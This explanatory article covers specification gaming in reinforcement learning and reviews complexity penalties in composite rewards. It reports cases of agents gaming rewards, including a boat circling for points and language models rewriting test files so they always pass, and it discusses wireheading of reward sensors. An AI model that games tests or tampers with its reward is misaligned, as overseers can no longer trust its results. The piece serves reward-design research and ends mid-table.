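# Specification gaming and reward penalties on complexity in learned controllers

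## Specification gaming and the parts of a composite reward

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A controller is the rule a robot, vehicle or program uses to pick its next move. The designer writes a function that scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to raise the score. Sometimes the score rises but the controller does not do the job the designer intended, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. A common remedy is to subtract penalties from the score for things like energy use, jerky motion, or a trick the designer has already caught. The result is a composite reward, and whether it helps depends largely on the purpose of each penalty.

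### States, actions and returns

A state describes the situation at one moment, an action is what the controller does in it, and a reward is a number that scores the result. In the notation of TU Delft's *Lecture 7 Reinforcement learning I*, the state at time step k is xₖ and the action is uₖ. The world's next state is xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), and the reward function ρ gives the reward rₖ = ρ(xₖ, uₖ). The policy, π, assigns an action to each state, and control engineers call it the control law or controller.

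Training does not aim at the reward of a single step. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Delft lecture illustrates its effect with a cleaning robot that can only step left or right along a line of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Picking up trash earns a reward of 5, picking up a power pack earns 1, and either one ends the run. Suppose the power pack is in cell 0, the trash is in cell 5, and the robot starts in cell 2. The trash is three moves away, so its return is 5γ², and the power pack is two moves away, so its return is γ. The trash has the higher return whenever γ is above 0.2. At γ = 0.1 the best policy is to go left and leave the trash, which is correct behaviour under the rewards and discount factor the designer chose.

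In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes that the objective is for the agent (the controller together with whatever it steers) to receive as much reward as possible during its behaviour. This objective does not require good decisions in states the agent never visits.

### The reward in the designer's head and the reward in the code

Call the measure of what the designer wants the true reward. Training seldom runs on it, because nobody can write it down or because checking it takes too long. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists two usual substitutes: a formula that somebody wrote by hand, and a model fitted to human feedback that may be noisy or inconsistent. Either one is a proxy reward. The paper defines the gap between the two rewards for each state s and action a,

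Δ(s, a) = R_proxy(s, a) − R_true(s, a),

and scores a policy by the average absolute size of that gap over the states and actions the policy visits.

The averaging matters more than the subtraction. A proxy can be badly wrong about situations that never come up, and no harm follows. But training moves the policy towards whatever the proxy overpays, so visits pile up where Δ is large and positive. (The absolute value also counts places where the proxy underpays. Those can put a controller off useful behaviour, but they offer nothing to exploit.)

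For a few tasks, a researcher can compute both the proxy reward and the true reward exactly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a language model one file in which to solve a number puzzle and a second file that tests the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True" without an error. The true reward checks the answer against the original puzzle, and the model never sees this reward during training. A run counts as hacking if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. This definition is very clear, but it requires an exact check of the true reward, which most designers of walking robots don't have.

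### Gaming, failing to learn, and tampering

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over. Ruling that out takes at least two more conditions, and it is easy to forget one. The red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

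Specification gaming differs from an ordinary failure to learn. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes accidents caused by a wrong objective, where maximising it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from those that occur under a right objective because there is too little data or the model cannot express the answer. A controller that has failed to learn scores badly on both the proxy and the true reward, and more training should help. A controller that games the proxy scores well on it but badly on the true reward, and more training may well make it better at gaming. Victoria Krakovna, quoted in Kotaku, reserved the term "specification gaming" for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

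A stronger training algorithm can make specification gaming worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm may miss the intricate solution that a slight misspecification permits, and so end up closer to what the designer intended. They also acknowledge that a surprising solution is not necessarily gaming. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, astonished experts but was a welcome novel solution. They place such cases on a spectrum and know of no objective way to separate gaming from welcome novelty.

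Tampering with the reward channel is a third kind of failure. Every reward, even the score of a board game, is physically implemented in some sensor or set of transistors, which an agent with enough reach could alter. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that interferes with the sensor that counts its score, often called wireheading. They classify this as reward hacking, while Krakovna and colleagues treat it as a separate category within the larger problem. Current work doesn't sharply separate the two either. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can cheat by changing the numbers in the puzzle or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The paper counts both as hacking, though the second is effectively tampering.

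The difference matters to anyone who plans to add penalties, because a penalty changes the reward formula, and an agent that can overwrite the formula's result also overwrites the penalty. For agents that plan ahead with a model of the world, Amodei and colleagues sketch a way around this, which is to attach negative reward to the plan of replacing the reward function before the agent carries it out.

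### A robot that reversed and a boat that circled

Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a standard learning algorithm called Sarsa on board a small Lego robot. In the line-following task, the robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, but had no action for reversing. It earned reward for staying on a marked path. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the list of cases that Krakovna collects, the robot learned to zigzag slowly backwards along a straight section by alternating left and right turns. This let it keep collecting reward on the same section without ever having to follow a curve.

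The fix was an extra reward for the action of moving forward. Rewarding only progress along the path would have been the natural repair, but the robot's few sensors could not support a reward based on position.

The other case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each pass to hit the same three targets as they reappeared. The learning itself had worked. Although the agent caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

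Krakovna and colleagues class the boat as a case of badly designed reward shaping, meaning extra reward that helps an agent on its way to the goal. The label fits only loosely, because in OpenAI's account the game does not directly reward progress round the course. The points for hitting targets were the reward itself, not an aid added to a reward for finishing. None of the remedies OpenAI proposed (human demonstrations, human feedback, transfer from similar games) is a penalty, whereas the fix for the Lego robot was to add one term to its reward.

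### The composite reward

That extra term is an instance of a general form. A designer usually has several concerns at once, and the training algorithm accepts one number. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, make a similar observation about ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI: all of them require a decision to take account of several factors that may conflict. The usual way of squeezing several concerns into one number is a weighted sum:

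r = r_task − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ

Here r is the reward that training uses at each step. The task term r_task rewards the job itself, such as targets hit, metres walked or trash collected. Each cost term cᵢ measures something the designer wants less of, such as motor effort, jerkiness, collisions or the controller's complexity, which has several competing definitions. The sum Σᵢ runs over all the costs. Each weight λᵢ is zero or greater and sets how much task reward one unit of cᵢ cancels.

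In the cleaning robot example, gradually increasing the weight on a movement penalty changes the best policy abruptly. The robot starts in cell 1 and loses λ for every move, with γ set to 1 so that time alone does not reduce the return. Fetching the trash then returns 5 − 4λ, and taking the power pack next door returns 1 − λ. These returns are equal at λ = 4/3. Below that value the best policy is to cross the room for the trash, and above it the best policy is to take the power pack.

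Bonuses fit the same form. The Lego robot had to choose one of three actions at every step, so a bonus b for moving forward is equivalent to a constant reward of b at every step minus a penalty of b for every turn. Over runs of a fixed length, the constant adds the same total to every policy's reward, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. That leaves a penalty term with weight b, where c is 1 when the robot turns and 0 otherwise. A robot that reverses by turning alone incurs this penalty at every step, while one that follows the path incurs it only when it steers.

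### Where the form comes from

The weighted sum is older than its use in machine learning. Optimal control, the branch of engineering that chooses control inputs by minimising a stated cost, has long relied on the quadratic cost

J = Σₖ (xₖᵀ Q xₖ + uₖᵀ R uₖ)

in which xₖ is now the state's deviation from where it should be, uₖ is the control input, and the superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that each product comes out as a single number. The matrix Q sets how much each kind of state error costs. The matrix R sets how much each kind of effort costs. (This R is a matrix of weights and has nothing to do with the reward functions above.) Flip the sign, and the first part becomes the task term and the second a weighted cost term.

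A single step with one state variable is enough to show the trade. Suppose the error is x, the input u changes it to x + u, and the controller minimises q(x + u)² + ρu², where q and ρ are the one-variable versions of Q and R. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −qx / (q + ρ).

The controller removes the whole error at once when ρ = 0, however large a command that takes. It removes half the error when ρ = q and a tenth when ρ = 9q. Only the ratio of ρ to q matters, so doubling both leaves u unchanged.

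Control engineers often choose the weights Q and R by trying values until the response looks right, rather than by working out how much energy use matters to them. The effort term may represent fuel, or it may be there only because nothing else in the sum limits the size of the command. Composite rewards in reinforcement learning have the same ambiguity.

### Three jobs for a cost term

The simplest reason to add a penalty to a reward is that the designer cares about the quantity being penalized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of reward hacking in which a drone earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. Battery charge was part of the true reward, but the proxy omitted it. Subtracting energy use brings the proxy closer to the true reward, and the correct weight is, in principle, the rate at which the operator would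 give up coverage to save charge.

Other reward terms serve only to guide learning. A robot rewarded only for reaching the trash may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, and a term based on its position can reward better moves along the way. Ideally, such a term speeds up training without changing the best policy, and shaping terms of one particular mathematical form provably leave that policy unchanged. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on this guarantee to add positional rewards to its test environment without creating a second, uncontrolled gap between proxy and true reward.

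Designers can also use a penalty to block an exploit, as the penalty on turning did for the Lego robot. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which some hiders learned to take a box and run with it endlessly when there was no explicit negative reward for leaving the play area. To add such a penalty, a designer has to know of the exploit or foresee it. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that might knock over a vase while moving a box. A designer who thought of the vase in advance could penalize breaking it, but a room holds many things that a robot can break, and the designer may not be able to list them all.

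Designers often combine penalties that serve different purposes in one reward formula, which doesn't record the purpose of each. Even a single penalty can serve several. In a legged robot, a penalty on motor torque may save battery, reduce thrashing early in training, and keep the robot from gaining reward by shaking its legs to exploit a flaw in the simulator. The penalty has only one weight, λ, and the three purposes may require different values. Saving energy might justify only a small λ, which could leave the robot still gaining reward from the shaking. A λ large enough to stop the shaking might make standing still the best policy.

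The mixture also makes evaluation harder. The torque penalty belongs in the designer's score for the finished robot if it stands for energy use, but not if it is only there to stop the shaking, because a robot that walks properly is no worse for using a little more torque. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. With a composite reward, logging each penalty term separately is also useful, because the total can rise while the task term falls if the weighted penalties fall by more.

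## What complexity means in a learned controller

To penalise complexity, a designer first needs a numerical measure of it. Researchers have used the word for at least four quantities, and the simplest controller by one measure can be the most complex by another.

| Quantity | Formula | Low when the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Σₜ ‖aₜ‖², or the same sum with motor torques | acts weakly |
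| Roughness | Σₜ ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | changes its action little from step to step |
| Information | mutual information I(S;A), or the entropy of the actions given the states | ignores the state, or acts predictably |
| Structure | number of rules, predicates or program nodes | has a short written form |

Here aₜ is the action at step t, which control engineers write as uₖ. If a robot has twelve joints, aₜ is a list of twelve numbers and ‖aₜ‖² is the sum of their squares. Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits needed to record what an observer could not have predicted, so a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. The mutual information I(S;A) is the number of bits that the state S reveals about the action A. A predicate is a single test, such as "speed is above zero", and a node is one operation, variable or constant in a program.

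Effort and roughness describe what the controller does, while structure describes how it is written down. A controller can be simple in one respect and complex in the other. For example, a one-line program can produce violent motion, and a neural network with a million parameters can produce none.

### Three controllers on a four-step run

For example, a machine with one motor could run for four steps under any of three controllers. A constant controller outputs 1 at every step. An alternating controller switches between +0.5 and −0.5. A coin-flipping controller picks +0.1 or −0.1 at random at each step.

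| | Constant at 1 | Alternating ±0.5 | Coin flips at ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 4 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Roughness | 0 | 3 | 0.06 on average |
| Entropy of the actions given the states | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The alternating controller jumps by 1 three times, which gives a roughness of 3. Each of the coin-flipper's three changes has size 0 half the time and 0.2 the other half, so the squared change averages 0.02. The 4-bit calculation assumes that the states contain no information about the coin flips.

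An effort penalty is therefore lowest for the coin-flipper, a roughness penalty is lowest for the constant controller, and an entropy penalty is equally low for the constant and alternating ones. If the measures are added together, the ranking depends on their weights. With equal weights on effort and roughness, the total penalty is 4 for the constant and alternating controllers and 0.1 for the coin-flipper. The constant controller's total falls below the coin-flipper's only when the roughness weight is more than 66 times the effort weight. (In a real task, the task term would usually rule out a motor that hardly moves.) Halving every action cuts both effort and roughness to a quarter, so a controller can lower its roughness by taking smaller actions, even though the coin flips stay just as random.

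The two information measures also disagree with each other. A controller with no memory can alternate only if something in the state, such as a clock, distinguishes odd steps from even ones. Its action then depends on the state to the extent of one bit per step. For the constant controller and the coin-flipper, that dependence is zero. The measures obey the relation

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A given S).

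Penalising the conditional entropy H(A given S) discourages a controller from acting randomly in a given state. Penalising the mutual information I(S;A) discourages it from responding to the state, and it can reduce that penalty to zero by choosing actions at random, regardless of the state.

How much structure a controller has depends on the language used to write it. A controller that chooses actions by coin flip is a very short program if the language has an instruction for random numbers. A controller that alternates between actions needs either a clock or a memory of its last action, and whoever designs the complexity measure decides whether that counts.

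### Effort and bang-bang control

The exact form of an effort penalty changes what the best controller does. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, worked this out for a system whose state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, with the action a limited to values between −1 and 1. The controller collects a reward that depends on the state and pays a cost c(a) for acting. By a standard result of optimal control, the best action at each moment maximises

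k·a − c(a),

where k stands for how much the rest of the run gains per unit of action.

With no penalty on action, this expression is a straight line in a, so its maximum is at one end of the range of a. The best controller then applies full force in one direction or the other, except when k is exactly zero. Engineers call this bang-bang control. If the penalty is |a|, the best action is 0 when k is between −1 and 1, and full force beyond that. If the penalty is a², the maximum is at a = k/2, so the action grows gradually with k until it reaches the limit, which is what most people have in mind when they ask for less effort. At k = 0.6, for example, the best action is 1 with no penalty, 0 with |a|, and 0.3 with a².

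Learned controllers behaved much as this theory predicts. Seyde and colleagues used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies such as a pole on a cart and a running cheetah. Six of the tasks had no penalty on actions. A learned controller usually draws each action from a bell curve over the allowed range, but they restricted some controllers to choosing between the two extremes. Across four training algorithms, the restricted controllers generally scored about as well as the normal ones. The normal controllers also drifted to the extremes, especially on the tasks with a spinning finger, a walker and a four-legged robot.

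Full-force switching can wear out real motors, so the obvious response is to penalize effort. Penalties on squared actions and on changes between actions made the four-legged robot's commands smaller and smoother. But its score on the original reward fell, and its gait was only slightly more robust to disturbances.

The penalty impaired learning more where rewards were rare. On versions of three tasks that gave feedback only near success, controllers that could choose small actions ended with a return of zero because they learned to keep their actions small before they found the reward. The bang-bang controller solved the same tasks because every action available to it incurred the same penalty, so it could not lower the penalty by choosing different actions. The best policy under the composite reward may still have been to do the task, but the penalty prevented training from finding that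 policy.

### Roughness and smooth control

Effort and roughness penalties are still standard in legged robots. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained controllers for five four-legged robots and two humanoids, using reward formulas that other researchers had designed for an earlier algorithm. The action in these systems is a target position for each joint. The squared action would not measure effort, because a leg can hold a constant target while its motor works against the robot's weight. Most of the rewards therefore penalize squared torque, and all of them have separate penalties for the squared change in action, ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖², and for squared joint acceleration.

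The weights vary between robots. Torque has a weight of 0.00001 on the two ANYmal robots and 0.0002 on three Unitree quadrupeds, while the reward for the Unitree H1 humanoid has no torque term. If each of twelve joints exerts 20 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 4,800, and the penalty is 0.048 at the ANYmal weight and 0.96 at the Unitree weight. The maximum reward for matching the commanded forward and sideways speed is 1.0 on ANYmal and 1.5 on the Unitree quadrupeds. Weights on different terms are harder to compare. On ANYmal the roughness weight, 0.01, is a thousand times the torque weight, but the two quantities have different units, so the ratio alone does not show which matters more.

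An older line of work took roughness out of the reward. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted two penalties from the objective that the training algorithm uses to adjust the policy:

J − λ_T ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖.

In the method, called CAPS, J is the usual measure of expected reward. The λ_T term penalises differences between the actions in consecutive states. The λ_S term penalises differences between the actions in the current state and in s̄, a copy of that state with a little random noise added.

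CAPS moves the penalty out of the reward for a practical reason. A penalty inside the reward influences the policy only through a second network that estimates future reward, and that estimate may be poor. The CAPS penalties are direct functions of the policy's outputs, so the algorithm can calculate exactly how each adjustment to the policy would change them. This works for smoothness because smoothness depends only on the actions. Collisions also depend on the world, so a designer would need a model of the world to penalise them this way.

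Mysore and colleagues checked the result with a measure of roughness they had not trained on. They broke the control signal into frequencies and averaged frequency times amplitude, so that fast, large oscillations gave a high number. This number fell in all sixteen combinations of four simulated tasks and four training algorithms. Reward rose in seven and fell in nine, often by less than the variation between runs. With one algorithm on a pendulum task, roughness fell from 43.9 to 5.92 thousandths and reward fell from −153 to −173. With another algorithm on a simulated four-legged "ant", roughness fell from 6.09 to 1.60 thousandths while reward rose from 3,735 to 4,257.

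They then flew the controllers on a real quadrotor drone and compared them with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had tried to get smooth flight with elaborate rewards.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight, best agent | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| CAPS, ten agents | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |
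| λ_T term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| λ_S term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Hand-tuned classical controller | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |

The current fell by 79 percent and the tracking error rose by about the same proportion. Mysore and colleagues considered an error under 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the smoothness terms, because the CAPS agents also trained on a much simpler reward. The classical controller tracked better than any of the learned ones and drew about a third of Neuroflight's current.

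A follow-up paper, *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), says the λ_T term influences smoothness more than the λ_S term does. The drone figures fit this claim poorly, because the λ_S term alone gave a smoother signal than the λ_T term alone. It also gave nearly twice the tracking error, so a designer who looked only at smoothness would have picked the less accurate controller.

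### Predictable actions

A smoothness penalty lowers the reward for a regular, energetic gait because the legs keep changing direction. An entropy penalty avoids this problem. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) penalises the entropy of a whole sequence of actions given the sequence of states, so a robot can move as much as the task requires, as long as it moves predictably.

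Nobody can compute this entropy directly, since it depends on the probabilities of entire action sequences. Their algorithm, TERL, estimates it with a second network that tries to guess the robot's actions. An encoder first converts each state sₜ into a list of 30 numbers, zₜ, and the policy chooses an action from that list. The prediction network then receives zₜ, the next list zₜ₊₁ and the previous action, and assigns a probability q to the action the robot took. The reward becomes

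r* = r + α log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₁),

where α is the weight. If the prediction network gave the action a probability of 0.5, the robot would lose 0.69α, and at a probability of 0.01 it would lose 4.6α. (With continuous actions q is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the term can also turn into a small bonus.) An imperfect predictor can only overestimate the entropy on average. Pushing the estimate down therefore pushes down an upper limit on the true value. Training adjusts the policy, the encoder and the predictor together.

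TERL can treat an action as predictable even if no observer could have foreseen it, because its predictor receives the next state and can sometimes work out the action from its effects. TERL also builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common training algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness at each step, and it keeps that bonus alongside the new penalty.

You et al. tested TERL on six simulated locomotion tasks, with 20 runs each. They compared it with SAC and with two earlier methods for learning simple policies, RPC and LZ-SAC. RPC limits how much information about the states reaches the policy's internal representation. LZ-SAC favours action sequences that compress well.

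| Task | TERL | SAC | RPC | LZ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 137 | 85 | 26 | 5 |
| Hopper Stand | 920 | 683 | 568 | 593 |
| Walker Walk | 972 | 962 | 940 | 939 |
| Cheetah Run | 842 | 811 | 772 | 787 |
| Humanoid Walk | 479 | 317 | 53 | 1 |
| Quadruped Walk | 918 | 738 | 842 | 595 |

TERL had the highest average on every task, although its margin over SAC on Cheetah Run was within the error bars. LZ-SAC scored below SAC on all six tasks, and RPC did so on five. All three methods are designed to produce simple behaviour, but on the humanoid TERL raised the score by half, while LZ-SAC and RPC reduced it to nearly zero.

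It is less clear that the penalty caused TERL's gains. You et al. offer this as a conjecture, and their test of the penalty's weight, α, gives some reason for doubt. They saved the robot's trajectories on Walker Walk and compressed the files. Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.001 shrank the files by only 2 percent, while raising it to 0.01 halved them. For five of the six tasks in the paper's table, α was 0.00001. You et al. treat SAC as TERL with α set to zero, but TERL also adds an encoder, so the comparison may not isolate the penalty. TERL's trajectories compressed better than those of the other methods, but a robot that walks well tends to have a regular gait whatever the reason for its success. You et al. report file sizes but no scores for the larger weights, so it is unclear how halving the file size affected performance.

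The gains in robustness were modest. With the robot's mass raised by half, TERL kept 80.3 percent of its normal score, compared with 73.2 percent for SAC. Under the strongest sensor noise, TERL kept 78.8 percent, compared with 77.7 percent for SAC and 79.9 percent for RPC. You et al. acknowledge that the penalty would hurt performance in tasks that demand unpredictability, such as poker.

### Actions that depend less on the state

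Wu and Sims (2026) penalise mutual information in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, and the controllers in their experiments lost reward. They wanted to model people and animals, whose limited attention and memory restrict how finely they can adapt each action to the situation. Their algorithm, MI-SARSA, is a small change to Sarsa, the method Vamplew ran on the Lego robot.

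MI-SARSA keeps a running record p(a) of how often the agent takes each action, regardless of state. The record starts out equal for all actions, and after each step it moves slightly towards the action just taken. The agent then learns from an adjusted reward,

r̂ = r − β (log π(a|s) − log p(a)),

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action in the current state and β is the weight. Suppose an agent on a grid moves up with probability 0.97 in a certain square. If all four moves are equally common overall, the charge for moving up is about 1.36β. If the agent moves up 70 percent of the time everywhere, the charge is only about 0.33β. Habits are cheap, and exceptions to them are expensive. Averaged over many steps, the charge approximates β times the mutual information between states and actions.

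Wu and Sims tried weights from 0 to 5 on two small grid worlds, with 50 runs for each weight. In Frozen Lake, the agent gets 10 for reaching a goal, loses 10 for falling into a hole, and loses 1 per step. In Cliff Walking, it loses 1 per step and 100 for stepping off the cliff. In both worlds, policies with lower mutual information earned lower returns. In Cliff Walking, the right move beside the edge differs from the right move elsewhere, so an agent penalized heavily for treating squares differently will sometimes fall.

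The penalty did help when the environment changed. Wu and Sims trained agents on a series of 20 environments, moving the holes or adding monsters every 100 episodes. At low β, performance dropped sharply after each change, and the drop shrank towards zero as β rose. But the return that agents eventually reached in each environment also fell steadily as β rose. At the highest values of β, performance even improved across a change, which Wu and Sims attribute to agents learning so slowly that they had not finished learning in the previous environment.

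The rise in TERL's scores is consistent with the fall in MI-SARSA's because the two methods penalize different quantities. A controller that reacts differently in every state, but always the same way in the same state, has zero entropy given the states and high mutual information. TERL would not penalize it, while MI-SARSA would do so at almost every step. The weights also differ greatly relative to the task, with β reaching five times the per-step penalty in both grid worlds. You et al. make a related criticism of methods that limit mutual information, which they say perform poorly because the controller acts on too little information about the state.

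### A bonus for complexity

Serfilippi, Franceschelli and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization*, add complexity to the objective instead of subtracting it. They take their definition from statistical physics, in which both a perfect crystal and an ideal gas count as simple. For a policy that chooses among N actions with probabilities pᵢ,

C = H · D, with H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ and D = Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1/N)².

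H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in the current state, and D measures how far the action probabilities are from equal. With two actions, a policy that always picks the same one has H = 0, and a policy that picks each half the time has D = 0, so their product, C, is zero for both. A policy that splits its choices 90 to 10 has H ≈ 0.325 and D = 0.32, which gives C ≈ 0.104.

The bonus C is meant to encourage exploration. The method modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which often includes an entropy bonus to stop the policy from settling too early on one action. If the weight on the entropy bonus is too high, it pushes the policy towards acting at random. C shrinks as the policy approaches randomness, so a badly chosen weight should do less harm.

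Serfilippi and colleagues tested five weights on each of six games and control tasks, with five runs per setting. On the platform game CoinRun, high entropy weights badly hurt ordinary PPO, while their version stayed level with or above PPO without a bonus. On two Atari games that need exploration, it matched or beat a well-tuned entropy bonus over a wider range of weights. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, the choice made almost no difference. The method mainly saves designers tuning time. The formula for D applies only to a finite set of actions, so the method does not yet cover the continuous motor commands of most robots.

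TERL's penalty favours a robot that always does the same thing in a given state, because such a robot has the lowest possible entropy given the states. But the same robot also has C = 0, the lowest value of the quantity that Serfilippi and colleagues try to raise.

### The size of the program

Penalties on structure are older than deep learning. Genetic programming copies, alters and recombines the programs that score best, and the resulting programs tend to keep growing after their scores stop improving. Researchers call this bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) repeats Poli and colleagues' definition, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

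The classic remedy, parsimony pressure, is a composite reward. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) credits it to Koza and gives the formula

f_sel(k) = f(k) − c·s(k),

where f(k) is the original score of program k, s(k) is its size and c is the weight. Suppose a program with 20 nodes scores 90 and one with 12 nodes scores 88. The larger program wins if c is below 0.25, and the smaller one wins if c is above it. *Genetic Programming for Evolving a Front of Interpretable Models for Data Visualisation* (2020) notes that the right weight is difficult to choose. It avoids the choice by treating score and size as separate objectives, which yields a range of programs from short to long and lets the user pick. Another option is to use size only to break ties, in which case the program with 20 nodes always beats the one with 12.

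Researchers want short programs not only for readability but also to reduce overfitting, where a program fits the accidents of its training data. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) studies programs that are formulas fitted to data. It derives a limit on how much worse such a formula can do on new data than on the data used to fit it, and one part of that limit grows with the number of program structures the search can choose from. Parsimony pressure steers the search towards smaller structures, of which there are fewer. This argument about overfitting assumes that the score itself is the right one.

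Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, apply the same idea to controllers. A BASIL policy is an ordered list of rules. The controller checks them from the top and takes the action of the first rule whose predicates all hold, or a default action if none does. The score that drives the evolution is

fitness = performance − λ · complexity,

where performance is the average return over five episodes and complexity is the total number of predicates. Evolution starts with 200 random policies. In each generation the best ones supply parents for the next, through mutations that change a threshold or add or remove a rule, and through crossovers that join the start of one list to the end of another. BASIL also caps the number of rules and keeps an archive with the best policy found for each combination of rule count and average threshold. The archive preserves variety, so a long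 policy does not have to compete directly with a short one for its place.

The comparison is with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural controller that had over 30,000 parameters on the first of the three tasks.

| Task | BASIL return | DQN return | BASIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 1 rule, 2 predicates |
| MountainCar | −88.7 | −108.2 | 5 rules, 7 predicates |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | −94.2 | 3 rules, 7 predicates |

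BASIL matched or beat the network on all three benchmarks and trained faster, taking under 4 seconds on CartPole compared with the network's 63. These benchmarks are easy and have few state variables, and Shahnazari and colleagues do not report results without the penalty (λ = 0). The scores therefore show that short rule lists can control these systems, but not how much the penalty helped to find them.

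The penalty seems to have had limited effect, because the policies still contain redundant rules and predicates. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policy's third rule covers every position above 0.3 and its fourth covers every position below 0.6, so its fifth rule can never apply. Most of the other predicates are also redundant, because the simulator doesn't let the car go past position 0.6 or roll left faster than 0.07. Except at those limits, all seven predicates reduce to one test of whether the car is moving right. The policy pushes right if it is and left otherwise. One of the Acrobot rules contains the same predicate twice.

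With any positive λ, deleting the redundant predicates would have raised the fitness without changing what the car did. The search probably stopped too soon to remove them. Shahnazari and colleagues ended a run once it found a near-optimal policy, which took seven generations on MountainCar. A complexity penalty therefore does not guarantee the simplest possible controller, and the number of predicates in the printed policy makes its behaviour look more complicated than it is.

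### Higher scores and less gaming

None of these gains is by itself evidence of less gaming, because nearly all the scores come from the benchmark's own reward, with or without the penalty. A test for gaming needs a separate measure of the true reward, like the hidden check in *Countdown-Code*. Robustness to noise or extra mass isn't evidence of less gaming either, since the researchers measured it with the same reward.

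The drone flights come closest to an outside check because electrical current and tracking error in real flight matter to a pilot regardless of the training reward. But Mysore and colleagues suspected that Neuroflight had overfitted its complicated rewards to the simulator, and the flight results cannot distinguish that overfitting from an exploit.

A controller can behave in ways nobody wanted even when its reward penalises several kinds of complexity. The reward for the Unitree G1 humanoid penalises torque, joint acceleration, changes in action and departures from the default pose. Sabatini and colleagues still found that a high final reward did not always mean natural movement, and they suggest that the reward design may need to be reconsidered. Whether simpler controllers tend to game less is a separate question.

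## When penalising complexity discourages gaming

The case for using complexity penalties against gaming rests on three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two are true. The first is that the exploit uses more of some quantity, such as energy or computation, than the intended behaviour does. The second is that the penalty measures that quantity. The third is that some penalty weight is high enough to make the exploit score lower than the intended behaviour, but low enough that doing the task still scores higher than doing nothing.

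### The range of weights that works

Let R and c be the task reward and the cost of the intended behaviour over a whole run. Suppose an exploit earns ΔR more task reward, where ΔR is positive, and incurs Δc more cost. With a weight of λ, the intended behaviour returns R − λc and the exploit returns R + ΔR − λ(c + Δc). The intended behaviour comes out ahead when λΔc is greater than ΔR. If Δc is positive, that means

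λ > ΔR/Δc.

If Δc is zero, the exploit scores ΔR higher at every penalty weight. If Δc is negative, the exploit is less complex than the intended behaviour, so raising the weight only increases its advantage.

The weight λ also has an upper limit, because a controller can usually do nothing, which earns no task reward and incurs no penalty. The intended behaviour scores higher than doing nothing only when λ is below R/c.

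For example, suppose the intended behaviour earns a reward of 10 and has a complexity of 4, while exploit A earns 12 and has a complexity of 9. If the penalty weight λ is between 0.4 and 2.5, the intended behaviour scores higher than both A and doing nothing. But no penalty weight makes it score higher than exploit B, which earns 11 and has a complexity of 3.

| Policy (task reward, cost) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
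|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (10, 4) | 10 | 9.2 | 6 | −2 | −6 |
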